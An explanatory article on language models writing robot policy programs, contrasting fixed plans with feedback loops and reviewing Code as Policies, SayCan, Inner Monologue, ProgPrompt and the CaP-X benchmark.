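# Language-model-generated code as robot and agent policies

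## Plans, policies and the loops in a robot program

Robots and software agents run on programs that read sensors or software state, choose an action and carry it out. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote those programs by hand. Since about 2022, with systems such as Code as Policies, researchers have had language models write them instead. The model gets a task in ordinary words and a list of functions the robot's software provides, and returns a program, usually in Python. A program like this, which selects a robot's or software agent's actions when it runs, is called a policy program.

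The aim stated in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is to replace the human engineer with a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and revise code over many turns. Hand-written control programs are precise and readable, but they take a long time to write and seldom carry over to a new task.

Two policy programs for the same task can have similar code but behave quite differently when something goes wrong. One plans the whole movement at the start and carries it out regardless of what happens, while the other measures again after every move. Planning researchers and control theorists had terms for this difference decades before language models wrote code.

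### Fixed sequences and rules

An open-loop plan is a list of actions a_0, a_1, …, a_T that a planner computes from the first state, s_0, before the robot moves. Whatever the sensors report afterwards, the list stays as it was. A policy is a rule that gives the next action from what the robot has observed so far:

a_t = π(h_t), where h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

Here o_t is the observation at step t, and h_t is the history of observations and actions up to that point. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the programs that its coding agents write. Each program is a Python class with a "reset" method, which starts an episode, and a "get_action" method, which receives the current state and returns one action. The class can keep variables between calls, so the action can depend on the whole history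 even though each call passes in only the latest state.

In control engineering, a system is closed loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle, as FBSwiki's *Introduction* defines the terms. In a robot's cycle, an action affects the world, sensors measure the result, and the readings inform the next action.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 50 cm along a table in steps of 5 cm, and slipping costs the block 10% of every step. A fixed plan would be:

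```
for i in range(10):
    push(5)
```

Each push moves the block 4.5 cm, so the block ends at 45 cm, and nothing in the program registers the missing 5 cm. Gupta and Srinivasa, in *Feedback Control*, a set of university lecture slides, give the general rule: open-loop control accumulates errors. A program that measures the block before each push looks hardly any longer:

```
while 50 - block_position() > 2.5:
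    push(5)
```

After ten pushes, the camera shows the block at 45 cm, 5 cm short of the target, so the program pushes again. The block is now at 49.5 cm, within the 2.5 cm tolerance, and the program stops after eleven steps. The tolerance is half a step so that the block cannot jump over the 5 cm band around the target, since no push moves it more than 5 cm.

An engineer who knew about the slip could have written eleven pushes into the fixed plan and reached the same 49.5 cm. But on a smoother table, where the block loses 20% of each step, those eleven pushes end at 44 cm. The measuring program, which contains no figure for the slip, makes twelve pushes and stops at 48 cm. LaValle (2020), in *8.1 Motivation*, calls this the implicit way of handling uncertainty. The designer provides an action for whatever state the robot ends up in, instead of modeling how the world may drift from the plan.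 LaValle argues that explicit models of uncertainty are far harder to get right, and that control engineers have done well without them for about a century.

Feedback can also fail, and FBSwiki lists two ways: instability and sensor noise that affects the motion. If the camera measures the block's position as 3 cm too far along, the measuring program stops after ten pushes with the block at 45 cm, the same place the blind plan left it. If the block jams against the edge of a tray, the loop above never ends, so a usable version also needs a limit on the number of pushes.

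Not every task needs feedback. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, state that a simple sequence of actions is enough when the starting state is known and the effect of every action is certain. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, likewise accepted execution without feedback only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

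Variation between runs and surprises during a run are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. In the test problems of Merler and colleagues, the number and position of the objects vary so much between instances that no single action sequence solves them all. Yet some of the successful programs only read the starting state, s_0, and adapt a standard sequence of movements to it. This is enough to handle a block that starts in a new place, but if the block slips partway through the run, the program has to measure again.

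### From branching plans to loops

A conditional plan falls between the fixed list and the loop. For example, a robot pushes a block and then looks at where it is. If the block is short of the target, the robot pushes again, and if it has gone past, the robot pulls it back. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such plans as policy trees. The top node holds the first action, and each possible observation leads down a branch to a node with the next action, until the plan ends. The path from the top to any node gives one history, h_t, and the node holds the action for that history, so a conditional plan is already a policy.

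The tree gets too large. With three possible observations (short of the target, at it, past it) and ten steps, a full tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9 = 29,524 nodes. At twenty steps it has more than 1.7 billion. A loop of a few lines produces the same behaviour. It pushes the block once, then measures it up to nine times, each time pushing if the block is short of the target, pulling if it is past, and leaving it alone if it is there. Going from ten steps to twenty changes one number in the code.

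Loops also need memory when one observation is not enough to choose an action. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the other door is worth −6.5 points on average, because there is still a 15% chance that the tiger is behind it. After two reports of the same side, that chance falls to about 3% and the average rises to about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two reports, so a program only has to store the current lead in a variable. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

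Even a graph with loops is too weak for some problems, because they require the agent to count without an upper limit. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that "in the limit, a plan is actually a program".

The idea of generating such programs automatically is older still. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) observed that reactive robot behaviour had until then been programmed only by hand, and proposed a planner that would write it. The planner produces a universal plan, which specifies a reaction for every situation that the planner anticipates, and the environment determines which part of the plan runs. Schoppers's thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, describes universal plans as a programming language in which a plan for two goals reuses the plan for each goal unchanged.

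Two years after Schoppers's first paper, Ginsberg answered with a counting argument in *Universal Planning*. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations, about a million for twenty sensors, and an explicit table or circuit that covers them all must in general grow at the same rate. In Ginsberg's example, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and its plan must cover more than 362,880 arrangements. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had found a compact plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was already stacked and which block to move first.

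The argument is sound for arbitrary rules, but many physical tasks are far more regular, as the pushing loop shows, and for those a short program can replace an enormous table. The fruitcake example is still relevant to policy programs, because a program can be short only if its perception functions return the right information. Ginsberg also concluded that an agent must do some thinking at run time, since no designer can prepare for everything, but conceded that one could plan ahead for all the reasonably likely cases.

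*Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) shows how little code a closed-loop rule can take. A program is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action, and the robot always carries out the action for the first true condition. Driving to a given place takes three rules: if the robot is there, it does nothing; if it is facing the place, it moves; otherwise, it rotates. If someone turns the robot around halfway, the second condition becomes false, so the robot rotates until it faces the place again and then drives on, even though no rule mentions being turned around.

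The older research had no way to get from a task to such a program without heavy computation. The exact methods of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. A language model writes the loop directly, without a search. Unlike the exact algorithm's policy, which was proven to be the best one, the generated loop comes with no proof that it works, so someone has to test it.

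The form of the answer also matters for safety, because some proposals for safer AI have the system return a plan for people to inspect instead of acting itself. A person inspecting the ten-push plan can read every command the robot will receive. To inspect the measuring loop, they must work out what it would do for each reading the camera might give, including wrong ones.

### The parts of the software

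A policy program usually controls a robot by calling primitives, functions that other people have written and tested, rather than by setting motor currents itself. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents build up robot skills, has one primitive that moves the robot's hand to a given position and orientation, and another that sets the gripper anywhere between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). A movement primitive often uses an inverse kinematics solver, which converts a desired hand position into joint angles.

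Perception functions turn raw images into data that code can use. In the setup of Fu and colleagues, one function takes a phrase such as "red cube" and marks the matching pixels in the camera image. The function "block_position" in the pushing example would combine this kind of tool with a depth measurement.

A simulator is software that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. Merler and colleagues give their coding agents access to one through two main calls, "reset", which produces a new starting arrangement, and "step", which carries out one action and returns the next state. A mistake in simulation can't damage the robot or its surroundings, so a model can test a program many times before anyone runs it on a real robot.

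The harness is the software around the language model. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model in charge of a simulated two-armed robot. It defines the harness by three components: a prompt that explains the robot and the rules, an interface that determines which sensor readings reach the model, and tools the model can call. The harness executes each call and returns the result to the model.

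The main alternative to generated code is vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into motions. They learn from recordings of robots at work. Some of the models that Yao and colleagues tested learned from 6,600 demonstrations. The two approaches can also be combined, with a program or an agent calling the trained network as one of its tools for part of a task.

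### Three nested loops

Feedback can enter a system built from these parts at three levels.

The motor loop is the innermost. Sensors in the joints measure each angle, and the robot's controller compares the reading with the commanded angle and corrects the motor, many times during a single push. Makers of industrial arms commonly stack several such loops in each joint, for current, velocity and position. But these sensors measure only the arm. In the ten-push plan, the hand may travel exactly 5 cm every time, under excellent feedback control, while the block falls 5 cm behind. Execution is closed loop with respect to the arm but open loop with respect to the block, so calling a robot "closed loop" means little without saying which quantity it measures.

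The generated code closes the program loop by calling a perception function and using the result to choose the next step. The "while" line in the pushing example does this without calling the language model. How quickly the program can react depends on the primitives. Nilsson pointed out that in conventional programming, a program that calls another waits until the called program returns. If "push(5)" takes two seconds and the block topples after half a second, the policy program cannot respond for another second and a half, unless the primitive itself checks for problems.

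The language model and its harness close the model loop. In each turn, as Fu and colleagues describe it, the model receives observations and writes a program, and the environment runs that program to the end before the next turn begins. The program may call many primitives, and each of those may run the robot's controller through many updates. If the block falls off the table, for instance, "block_position" raises an error because it can't find the block, the harness passes the error message to the model, and the model writes new code to search the floor. The first program didn't have to account for the fall because the model could respond to it at run time, which is the kind of run-time thinking that Ginsberg asked for.

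Yao and colleagues write the model loop, too, as a policy over the history. The formula is essentially the same as for a policy program, but the steps are larger, because one of the model's actions may be a whole program with its own loop.

Nesting works only if the inner loops are faster than the outer ones. *Cascade Control*, a textbook chapter on industrial controllers that set targets for other controllers, treats this as a strict requirement. The pushing robot's arm must likewise come to rest before the code measures the block, or the measurement will be out of date. The model loop is the slowest, and a simulator can hide the delay. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that a simulated scene pauses while the agent reasons, whereas a real one may keep changing.

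A system need not use all three loops. Merler and colleagues test frozen programs, which are no longer edited and run without the model that wrote them, so the code has to provide all feedback above the level of the motors. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a system with no generated program, in which the language model looks at three camera images on every turn and either names the next target for the robot's hand or gives up.

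Published labels do not always distinguish these cases. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) contrasts an agent that decides at run time with "a program generated in advance", and *ASPIRE* contrasts an "open-loop program" with an agent that observes, reasons, acts and verifies. Both contrasts concern the model loop. A program that a model wrote in advance may still measure the block before every push, and the only way to tell is to read its code.

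## Reading a generated program: fixed plan or controller?

The same language model may write a fixed plan for one command and a controller for the next, so knowing which system produced a program is not enough to tell which kind it is. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems in which code connects language models to their surroundings, lists feedback loops and branches on perception among the things that policy programs specify, but a particular program may have both or neither. Anyone judging a program needs a way to read it and an experiment to confirm the reading.

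### Four steps and an experiment

The reading goes as follows:

1. Mark every place where an observation enters. Most are calls to perception functions, but a caller can also pass readings in as arguments, and some primitives take readings of their own.
2. Follow each observation to the actions that depend on it. It can set the target of a movement, choose a branch or end a loop. A reading that does none of these has no effect on the robot.
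3. Work out how old the reading is when the robot acts on it. A position measured inside a loop is new on every pass, while one measured above the loop gets older with each pass.
4. Find what ends each loop, what happens if that condition never comes true, and what the robot is doing when the loop stops.

To test whether a program is open loop, the tester runs it twice from the same arrangement and, in the second run, moves one object after the program has measured its position and before the robot reaches it. If the robot receives the same commands both times, apart from small differences due to sensor noise, the program is open loop with respect to that object. If the commands differ by more than that, the program, a primitive or the language model has closed a loop, and a log of function calls and model calls should show which. The tester has to read the program first to know what to move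 and when, because a program can track a moving block while relying on an old position for the bowl.

Read in this way, programs fall into four kinds:

| Kind | When it senses | If a block moves during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Never | The robot goes to the place written in the code |
| Read-once program | Before the first action | The robot goes to where the block was at the start |
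| Checkpoint program | At set points, such as after a grasp | The robot responds at the next check, if that check covers the block |
| Re-sensing program | Before every action | The next action takes the new position into account |

The ten-push plan is a fixed sequence, and the loop that measures the block before each push is a re-sensing program. Fixed sequences and read-once programs run open loop, while checkpoint and re-sensing programs run closed loop. The benefit of running closed loop depends on how much time passes between readings.

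An "if" statement alone does not show whether a program is a fixed plan or a controller. Course slides from UT Austin (2023) reproduce a program that puts a red block to the left of the rightmost bowl. The program looks for the bowl, and if there is none, the robot says so. Otherwise the program computes a point 10 cm left of the bowl and puts the block there. The program does all its sensing before the first movement, so it is a read-once program with a branch. If someone bumps the bowl while the arm is fetching the block, the block lands 10 cm left of where the bowl used to be.

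### Programs from Code as Policies

The bowl program comes from a system that a group at Google built in 2022. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, print many of its programs. The listings here shorten some names and add comments. This one stacks blocks in an empty bowl, with its helper function written out in place:

```
bowl = parse_obj('empty bowl')     # an observation
blocks = parse_obj('blocks')       # the last observation
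names = [bowl] + blocks
for i in range(len(names) - 1):
    put_first_on_second(names[i + 1], names[i])
```

The function "parse_obj" turns a description into the names of objects. Both calls come before the first movement, so this is a read-once program, even though it contains a loop. The experiment could easily mislead here because the list holds names instead of positions, and the pick-and-place primitive has to locate each object itself. If a tester slides the third block across the table before its turn, the arm can still fetch it, so the program looks like a controller.

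A better disturbance is to take the second block off the stack after the robot has placed it. The program then puts the third block on the second, wherever the second now lies, and ends normally with two piles. The stale variable is "names", which fixes the order of work but doesn't record what the robot has built. A block missing from the list at the start is also never added.

Another program moves a robot to the right until it sees an apple:

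```
while not detect_object("apple"):         # new on every pass
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

This is a re-sensing program. The command sets a velocity and doesn't wait for a movement to finish, so the program can run detection again while the robot is moving. If the velocity is in metres per second and each detection takes half a second, the robot travels 5 cm between detections.

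These two lines can fail in several ways. If there is no apple, the loop never ends. If the detector misses the apple while it is in view, the robot drives past and may never see it again. For example, if the detector misses a visible apple one time in five, the apple stays in view for two looks, and the misses are independent, the robot fails to stop 4% of the time. The code also never sets the velocity back to zero, so if the primitive holds the last velocity until it receives another, the robot keeps moving even after the loop exits correctly.

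The next command was to do it again, but faster, to the left and with a banana. The new code had a velocity of −0.2 and the word "banana", but still no stop command. The user then asked why the robot had stopped, and the generated code was a line that makes it say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." That sentence is a constant that doesn't depend on any sensor reading, so the robot would give the same explanation if a chair leg had blocked its wheels.

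A third program moves a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, for as long as it is left of a blue bowl:

```
while get_pos('red block')[0] < get_pos('blue bowl')[0]:   # reads both
    target = get_pos('red block') + [0.05, 0]              # reads the block again
    put_first_on_second('red block', target)               # a full pick-and-place
```

Neither of the two example programs in the model's prompt had a loop, but this code loops and measures both objects on every pass. If someone moves the bowl 20 cm further right, the robot makes about four more moves. If a grasp fails, the block is still left of the bowl, so the robot tries again. The robot can't respond during a move, though, because the program waits for each pick-and-place to finish.

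Measuring the bowl's position only once, before the loop, would make the program open loop with respect to the bowl. The program would still correct for a slipping block, but if the bowl moved, it would stop at the bowl's old position. Without a time limit, either version would loop forever if the block were stuck to the table.

Some loops call the language model through a function that looks like ordinary code. Liang and colleagues present a program that repeatedly moves the red block 30 cm to the right while it is the leftmost block. The program calls "parse_obj('the left most block')", which queries the language model, before the loop and again at the end of each pass. Without the second call, the stored name would stay "red block" and the loop would never end.

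In this system, "parse_obj" sends the description to the language model, runs the code that comes back and returns the result. A loop that calls "parse_obj" therefore waits for the model on every pass. According to the project page for *Code as Policies*, the long pauses in its videos come mostly from model queries and rate limits. Such a program can run without the model only if someone replaces "parse_obj" with fixed code.

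A program for moving a coke can "a bit to the right" is a checkpoint program. It repeatedly moves the gripper toward the can until a perception function detects the can in the gripper. Then it closes the gripper, moves it 10 cm and opens it. During these last steps, the program reads only the gripper's position, so if the can slips out as the fingers close, the robot still moves the empty gripper 10 cm and opens it.

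### How the system wrote and ran its programs

Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, generated these programs. Each prompt contained import lines as hints, which named available functions such as "get_pos". It also contained example programs, each with its instruction written as a comment above the code. The harness added the new instruction as another comment, and Codex continued the text with a program. Earlier instructions and their code could stay in the prompt, which made commands like "undo that" possible.

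A generated program could call functions that did not exist yet. The harness parsed the code, looked for undefined functions and used a separate prompt to have the model write each one. It also searched the new functions, and repeated this until nothing was undefined. For example, when one program needed the area of an object's bounding box, the model wrote a function that multiplied width by height, using another function called "get_obj_bbox_xyxy". The prompt did not specify what that function returned, but the model correctly inferred the format from its name. The main program that a reviewer reads may therefore be only an outline, with the code that makes the observations several functions further down.

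Before running anything, the harness rejected code with import statements, calls to "exec" or "eval", or names that begin with two underscores. It then passed the code to Python's "exec" function, along with a dictionary of the functions the code could call. These checks limit what the code can access on the computer, but not where it moves the arm. Liang and Zeng (2022), in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, warned that unless someone checks each program by hand, it may cause unintended behaviour on physical hardware.

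The model received no automatic report of what happened during a run. Liang and colleagues tried using a language model to repair faulty code, but the repairs were inconsistent and sometimes changed what a function did, so they left this step out. Apart from the hidden calls in functions like "parse_obj", the model was called again only when a person gave another command.

### What the scores measured

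Liang and colleagues first tested code generation by itself. They wrote 37 robotics problems, each asking for one function, and counted an answer as correct if it passed human-written tests. The largest Codex model solved 35 problems (95%) when it recursively defined missing functions, and 30 (81%) when it did not. A smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%, so the method needed a fairly capable model.

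The problems include finding the closest point in a set and computing the output of a simple controller. The tests supply the numbers and check the answer, so they measure whether the formula is right but not whether the numbers would still be right a second later on a real table. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, describes this gap as the central bottleneck for robots, because code uses discrete symbols while physical execution is continuous and partly random.

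Code has a clear advantage in arithmetic. Liang and colleagues asked a model 51 questions about which object or position matched a description, such as the block closest to a bowl. The model got 98% right by writing code, 58% by reasoning step by step in words and 35% by answering directly. This is a good reason to have a model write programs, but it applies equally to read-once programs and controllers.

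The robot scores come from a simulated tabletop with coloured blocks and bowls, tested on 14 types of instruction with 50 episodes for each task. Liang and colleagues compared their programs with CLIPort, a neural network that learned from 30,000 demonstrations, and with a planner in which a language model wrote the steps in ordinary words. The table gives success rates in percent. "New details" are colours, corners or directions that did not appear in the training data or the prompts.

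| Tasks | CLIPort, simulator ends the run | CLIPort, ten actions | Planner in words | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known instructions and details, multi-step | 78.8 | 18.4 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Known instructions and details, spatial | 97.3 | 57.3 | n/a | 89.3 |
| Known instructions, new details, multi-step | 36.8 | 8.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
| Known instructions, new details, spatial | 0 | 0 | n/a | 73.3 |
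| New instructions and details, multi-step | 0 | 0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| New instructions and details, spatial | 1.3 | 0 | n/a | 62.0 |

CLIPort cannot detect when it has finished a task, so for the first column of results the simulator stopped it as soon as the task was complete. It would not have this help on a real table. The generated programs did not do best on every task. When the instruction was to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, they succeeded in 60% of episodes and the planner in 92%.

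CLIPort runs closed loop, choosing each action from a new camera image, but it scored lower than the programs in most rows of the results table because the tasks didn't require feedback. None of the 14 instructions contains an "until" or a "while", and a program that reads the scene once can satisfy all of them. The hard part was picking the right objects and coordinates. A scripted detector supplied the positions, and a scripted primitive did the picking and placing. Later tests measured how much such primitives contribute.

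Results from a noisier version of the same simulated table suggest that the planner's success in the comparison by Liang and colleagues depended heavily on low noise. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added random errors to the camera image, the primitive's choices and the placing positions. On "stack all the blocks", a language planner that knew only which objects were present succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 94% for the planner in Liang and colleagues' comparison. The noise may not account for the whole drop, because Huang and colleagues also used a learned pick-and-place primitive instead of a scripted one.

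The evidence on loops in *Code as Policies* consists of demonstrations in which real robots carried out commands such as waiting for an egg to appear and then putting it on a green plate, or circling a bar stool until a banana came into view. Liang and colleagues did not score these runs, explaining that open-ended tasks are difficult to evaluate.

The most reactive programs are in an appendix on "toy tasks". One balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its core amounts to two lines:

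```
control = theta + theta_dot             # lean of the pole, plus how fast it changes
direction = 0 if control < 0 else 1     # 0 is left, 1 is right
```

If the pole leans 0.05 to the right but is already swinging back at 0.1, the sum is −0.05 and the cart moves left. The function has no loop, but it is still a re-sensing program because the simulator calls it at every step with new readings. It also receives the cart's position and speed but doesn't use them to choose an action, so nothing in the code keeps the cart from drifting to the end of its track.

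The other appendix program is an impedance controller, which computes joint torques that pull the robot's hand toward a target like a spring, and this one leaves out gravity. Both appendix controllers ran in simulation, although the abstract of *Code as Policies* mentions impedance controllers and real robots in the same sentence. Liang and colleagues give no success rates for either controller. For the pole-balancing controller, the pole had to start nearly upright. The model also needed "PD control", the name of the standard method, in the function's name, and a note on the output format. Without these hints, the code could look reasonable and still fail.

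### Feedback in SayCan, Inner Monologue and ProgPrompt

Other systems from 2022 used feedback at different points. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan and its tests on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. SayCan generates no code. Instead, it chooses one skill at a time from a set of learned skills, such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model estimates the probability that it is the right next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A learned value function uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two probabilities, then repeats the process until the model's choice is "done".

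The value functions therefore provide the feedback between skills, while the language model receives no information about outcomes. Suppose the robot fails to pick up the sponge. The list of past steps still includes the pickup, so the model might give "bring it to you" a probability of 0.8 and another pickup 0.05. If the value functions return 0.2 for bringing and 0.9 for picking up, the products are 0.16 and 0.045. Bringing scores higher, so the robot drives off without the sponge. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary feedback may be missing when a skill fails.

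The value functions helped the robot account for its current situation. For 11 of the 101 test instructions, the robot started with the task at different stages of completion. On these, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 64% of the time, compared with 18% without the value functions. In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of all the instructions and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

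Inner Monologue closes the model loop by having the harness add a line of text to the prompt after each step. The line reports whether the skill succeeded or which objects are visible, and the model uses it to choose the next skill. Huang and colleagues compared this with a version that read the scene only once, using a real arm whose movements they made slightly inaccurate. The full system succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 45% with only object reports, 40% with only success reports, and 20% for the read-once version. Each kind of report covered failures that the other missed, since the read-once plan left out objects hidden at the start, and the robot did not retry failed grasps without success reports. Each task had only ten runs, but the gap is large.

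Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the move-an-object experiment in the kitchen, with people interfering so that skills failed. SayCan's success rate fell from 50% to 12.5% on picking and placing, and from 83% to zero on drawer tasks. Inner Monologue's rates with interference were 33% and 44%. Over all 120 kitchen runs, with and without interference, the success rates were 30.8% for SayCan and 60.4% for Inner Monologue. However, people supplied the object descriptions in the kitchen, so the figures show what a model can do with good feedback more than what the robot's own perception could provide. Even with this feedback, the model sometimes ignored it and chose skills for objects that weren't there.

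*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) is closest in form to a policy program. It prompts a language model to write Python-like plans with assertions, which are statements that must be true before the next action. For example, before the robot opens a microwave, the plan asserts that the robot is close to it, and if it isn't, the robot first has to find it. These plans are checkpoint programs. The code determines what happens after each check, but in the simulated household where Singh and colleagues tested the plans, a language model judged from a description of the relevant objects whether each assertion held. A plan does not check again after the recovery step, so if "find" fails, the next action runs anyway.

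With the GPT-3 model, plans with assertions completed 34% of tasks (17 of 50 runs), compared with 28% (14 of 50) for plans without them. That difference is within the variation between repeated runs. The simulator was also deterministic, so a given action always had the same effect. A failed assertion usually meant that the model had left a step out of the plan, so the test provides little evidence of how well assertions handle unexpected events.

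On a physical arm, Singh and colleagues could not reliably track the state of the scene, so they left the assertions out. The plans became sequences of pick-and-place calls based on the objects detected at the start. Seven of nine runs succeeded. One of the other two failed when the gripper malfunctioned, and the plan had no check that could have caught it.

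## Choosing what the program can sense and command

Before the model writes any code, the designer decides which functions it can call. High-level primitives carry out a whole task, such as finding a good grasp on a named object, so the generated code doesn't have to handle images or geometry. In *Code as Policies*, for example, a single pick-and-place function located the objects, moved the arm and worked the gripper, so the generated code only had to specify which object to move and where to put it. Low-level primitives each do one step, such as marking an object's pixels or converting a hand position into joint angles, and the generated code has to combine them.

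The choice also affects what a success shows about the model. In the dissertation *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, Fu (2026) points out that a program may only need to call a function like "stack_objects_in_order", in which human engineers have already solved the hard part. Finding out how much the model contributes requires removing such functions and measuring how performance changes.

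### Lifting a cube, written twice

Fu prints a program that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote for the instruction "lift the red cube" using high-level primitives. With its comments shortened, it comes to six lines:

```
grasp_pos, grasp_quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")   # the only observation
open_gripper()
goto_pose(grasp_pos, grasp_quat, z_approach=0.1)        # come in from 10 cm above
close_gripper()
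lift_pos = grasp_pos + np.array([0, 0, 0.2])
goto_pose(lift_pos, grasp_quat)                         # up 20 cm
```

The first call returns a position and an orientation for the hand. The program stores the orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that encode a rotation. This is a read-once program because all the sensing happens in the first call. If the fingers miss the object, the arm still raises the empty hand by 20 cm and the program ends normally.

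With low-level primitives, the first line alone turns into something like this, again slightly shortened:

```
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb, depth = cam["images"]["rgb"], cam["images"]["depth"]
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
if not masks:
    print("No red cube found.")
    return
mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"], mask.astype(np.int32))
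best = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[np.argmax(scores)]      # camera to world coordinates
grasp_pos = best[:3, 3]
grasp_quat = R.from_matrix(best[:3, :3]).as_quat()
```

The camera supplies a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to each point. SAM 3, an image segmentation model, produces masks of the pixels that match "red cube", and the code keeps the mask with the highest score. A grasp-planning neural network then outputs several possible hand poses, each with a confidence score. These poses are relative to the camera, so the code multiplies the best one by the camera's pose to get coordinates the arm can use. The code for moving the arm is also longer, because it must calculate the point 10 cm above the cube, solve for the joint angles and then move the joints.

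The last line is easy to get wrong because SciPy, which provides "as_quat", puts the scalar part of a quaternion last, while the "solve_ik" primitive expects it first. For a hand that should point straight down, SciPy might return (1, 0, 0, 0), which means no rotation in the other convention, so the hand would point straight up. Python raises no error, because both versions are arrays of four numbers. The code must reorder the numbers before it moves the arm. A model that calls "sample_grasp_pose" doesn't have to handle this conversion.

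The extra work lets the code reject a doubtful mask, choose a different grasp or repeat a search with different wording. But even these functions are well above the motor loop. `move_to_joints` returns only when the movement is over, so the code can't observe the cube while the hand approaches. `close_gripper` returns nothing, so the code needs another camera image to check whether the gripper is holding anything.

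### One test in eight versions

Fu and colleagues built CaP-X (ICML 2026) to measure how much models depend on such functions. Its benchmark, CaP-Bench, has 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write programs for seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and handing an object from one arm to the other. The newest models date from late 2025, so the absolute scores will understate what current models can do.

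The benchmark has eight tiers, with 100 trials for each task and tier. In the four single-turn tiers, the model writes one program and gets no feedback. In the four multi-turn tiers, it gets feedback after each program and can write another. The harness never resets the scene during a trial, so each new program starts with the scene as the previous one left it.

| Tier | Turns | Functions | Perception and feedback |
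|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | High-level | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | High-level | Estimates from camera and depth images |
| S3 | One | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera and depth images |
| S4 | One | Low-level, no examples | Camera and depth images |
| M1 | Several | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages |
| M2 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus the current camera image |
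| M3 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus a text description of the scene and its changes |
| M4 | Several | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

The gap between S1 and S2 shows how much imperfect perception hurts performance, and the gap between S3 and S4 shows how much usage examples help. Comparing S2 with S4 isolates the effect of the functions' level of abstraction, since neither tier includes examples. M1 lets the model react to printed output, M2 and M3 add visual information in two forms, and M4 tests whether feedback can make up for missing high-level functions.

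For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote programs using the same functions. Their programs averaged 88.5% on the single-turn tiers, which Fu and colleagues treat as close to the best that a script written in advance can do. But the comparison favors the humans, who ran and debugged their programs until they worked reliably. This took a few hours for lifting or stacking cubes and two to three weeks for inserting the peg or handing over an object. In the single-turn tiers, the model has to get the program right without running it.

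### What the high-level functions were worth

The models' average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, and no model matched the human programs at S4. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, even the strongest models failed at most tasks without the high-level functions. Because S3 adds usage examples, which helped almost every model, the drop from S2 to S3 understates how much the high-level functions helped.

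Programs crashed more often at the lower levels, but Fu and colleagues attribute only part of the fall in success to faulty code. A program can also run without errors and still fail the task, for example if it puts the components of a quaternion in the wrong order. A builder who checks only whether programs run without errors will overestimate how well low-level code works.

Restacking showed a different weakness. The models had functions that could locate each cube, but when given a short instruction and no picture, they did not write code that first checked how the cubes were arranged, so their programs failed. Fu and colleagues ended up testing this task only with several turns.

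High-level functions also rule out some useful behaviour. For the spill task, one low-level program first used Molmo, a model that points at objects in images, to locate "brown spill", then segmented the stain from the resulting point. If that failed, it searched for "stain", and then for "brown liquid". A single function for finding objects would have fixed one search method in advance. However, a looser fallback description is more likely to match the wrong thing.

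Fu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge coding agents mainly on low-level primitives. That makes sense for measuring a model, because the engineers' work then doesn't inflate the score. But it is poor advice for someone who needs a working robot, since giving the model a good grasping function, if one exists, would help.

### Telling the model what happened

The multi-turn tiers return the results of running a program to the model, and the three high-level ones differ in what they return. In M1, the harness returns the program's printed output and any error message. This raised success for most models. They had no picture of the scene, but they could write code that measured it and printed the result. For instance, successful programs compared the heights of the two cubes to confirm that they were stacked.

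Printed numbers can also show a fault inside a primitive. In one restacking run, the grasp function raised no error but returned a point near the base of the arm, about 65 cm from the red cube. The printed positions showed the mismatch, and on the next turn the model added a check that discards any grasp within 20 cm of the base and uses the cube's own position instead.

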